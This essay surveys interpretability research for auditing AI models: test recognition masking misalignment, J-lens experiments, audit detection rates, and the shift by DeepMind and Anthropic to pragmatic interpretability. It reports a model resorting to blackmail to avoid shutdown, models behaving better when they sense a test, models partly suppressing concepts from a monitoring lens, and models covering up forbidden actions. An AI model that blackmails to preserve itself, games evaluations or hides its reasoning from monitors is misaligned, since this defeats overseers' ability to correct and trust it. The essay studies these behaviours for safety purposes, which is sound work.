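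Developers most want to predict how a model will behave when it isn't being tested. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), this was because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction representing this recognition from the model's hidden vectors, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

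Gurnee and colleagues did something similar with the J-lens. In their scenario, an AI assistant learns from emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71 per cent of them it wrote that the situation was a test. After the researchers removed the directions for about 30 tokens, such as "fictional" and "scenario", the model mentioned a test in 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 7 per cent (13 of 180).

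The original score was therefore misleading, because the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. But the 7 per cent figure is a poor forecast of behaviour outside tests. It comes from only six prompts, all designed to tempt the model, and removing 30 directions may affect more than the model's belief that it is being tested. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds.

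The workspace account also led to a more unusual prediction about training. If a model's silent reasoning consists partly of things it could say, then changing what it would say when interrupted should also change how it behaves without interruption. The researchers took unfinished tasks by Haiku 4.5, added a question asking it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on good answers. Its behaviour then improved on tasks where nobody asked the question. Removing the directions for words such as "ethical" and "honest" largely reversed the improvement. This successful prediction supports the account more strongly than explaining behaviour the researchers had already seen would.

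### Why a clean reading proves little

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, is optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but he says that "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry 2026, *Whatever the Odds*).

The value of a clean audit result depends on how often the audit detects real problems. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden harmful aim, and an audit detects 75 per cent of these while raising a false alarm for 5 per cent of the others. After a clean result, the chance that the model has such an aim falls from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent. If the audit detects only 20 per cent of harmful aims, the chance falls only to 8.6 per cent. Researchers can measure the detection rate on models they have deliberately misaligned, but nobody knows whether it would be the same for aims that arose by accident. An alarm is easier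 to deal with because investigators have something specific to confirm or reject.

The line-break experiment suggests one way an audit could fail. Sonnet used the line's length, but no numbers appeared in the lens's lists. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour might bypass the J-space in the same way. An audit could also miss a concept that takes several tokens to write.

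A vector may contain information that the lens is too noisy to show. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, trace part of the noise to positions in the text that distort the average Jacobian. Their improved lens sorts hidden vectors into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each, and gives little weight to the clusters that produce poor readings. It found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, so some readings that looked empty with the original lens were probably failures of the lens.

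A model might also suppress a concept so that the lens doesn't show it. Gurnee and colleagues had models copy a sentence while either ignoring a concept or thinking about it. The concept appeared in the lens's lists much less often when the models were told to ignore it, but still more often than when it wasn't mentioned at all, so these models could suppress it only partly. The experiment didn't test what would happen if training rewarded a model for keeping a concept out of the lists.

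If the Alignment Research Center learns to deduce a network's behaviour from its weights, its method could in principle avoid these problems, because nobody would need to know which state to look for. Henry reports that the center's head, Paul Christiano, puts the chance of a game-changing success at 5 or 10 per cent but still thinks the approach is probably the most promising option for the effort involved.

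### What two laboratories decided

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to understand models completely. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that the DeepMind team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering for what they call pragmatic interpretability. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on tasks with a clear result, such as making a model's alignment tests work again.

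Sparse autoencoders were part of the reason. The team had spent much of 2024 on them. It judged its progress by how accurately a dictionary could reconstruct hidden vectors with few entries, but could not say what accuracy would be good enough. It learned more from practical tests, such as the one in which the harmful-request detectors did worse than an ordinary probe. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) also quotes the team as saying that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act as agents and reason at length.

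This is evidence that complete understanding was too slow or too hard to reach with the methods of 2024 and 2025. Nanda told Robert Wiblin in a 2025 interview that he saw no realistic path to the robust guarantees some people want from interpretability. But the team says it can't rule out that more ambitious goals would succeed with enough time and investment. It also made its decision ten months before Cammarata reopened the question of readable neurons in an essay, so the decision wasn't a judgment of that work.

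Some objections to the change have little to do with how readable models are, and people who agree on every experiment about neurons and circuits could still disagree about them. One commenter on the announcement argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting the practical effects of their theories before developing them. Others replied that most progress comes from modest steps.

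Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to break networks into interpretable components and explain how these produce behaviour. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It is also continuing basic research on how models think and generalise.

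A partial reading is useful partly because a model's written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

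Anthropic's decision shows that the company considers partial readings useful enough to base its safety work on them. The decision is weaker evidence on whether complete understanding is possible, because Lindsey's reasons for it are about urgency. Most of the change also came before the neuron studies of October and November.

When models write down less of their reasoning, reading their hidden vectors becomes more valuable, but not necessarily easier. A lens can show the unwritten steps if they pass through the J-space, as the intermediate results did when Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. In that example, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's lists in that order. But if newer models handle such steps more like Sonnet handles line breaks, the same lens could show none of them even when the model gets the answer right.
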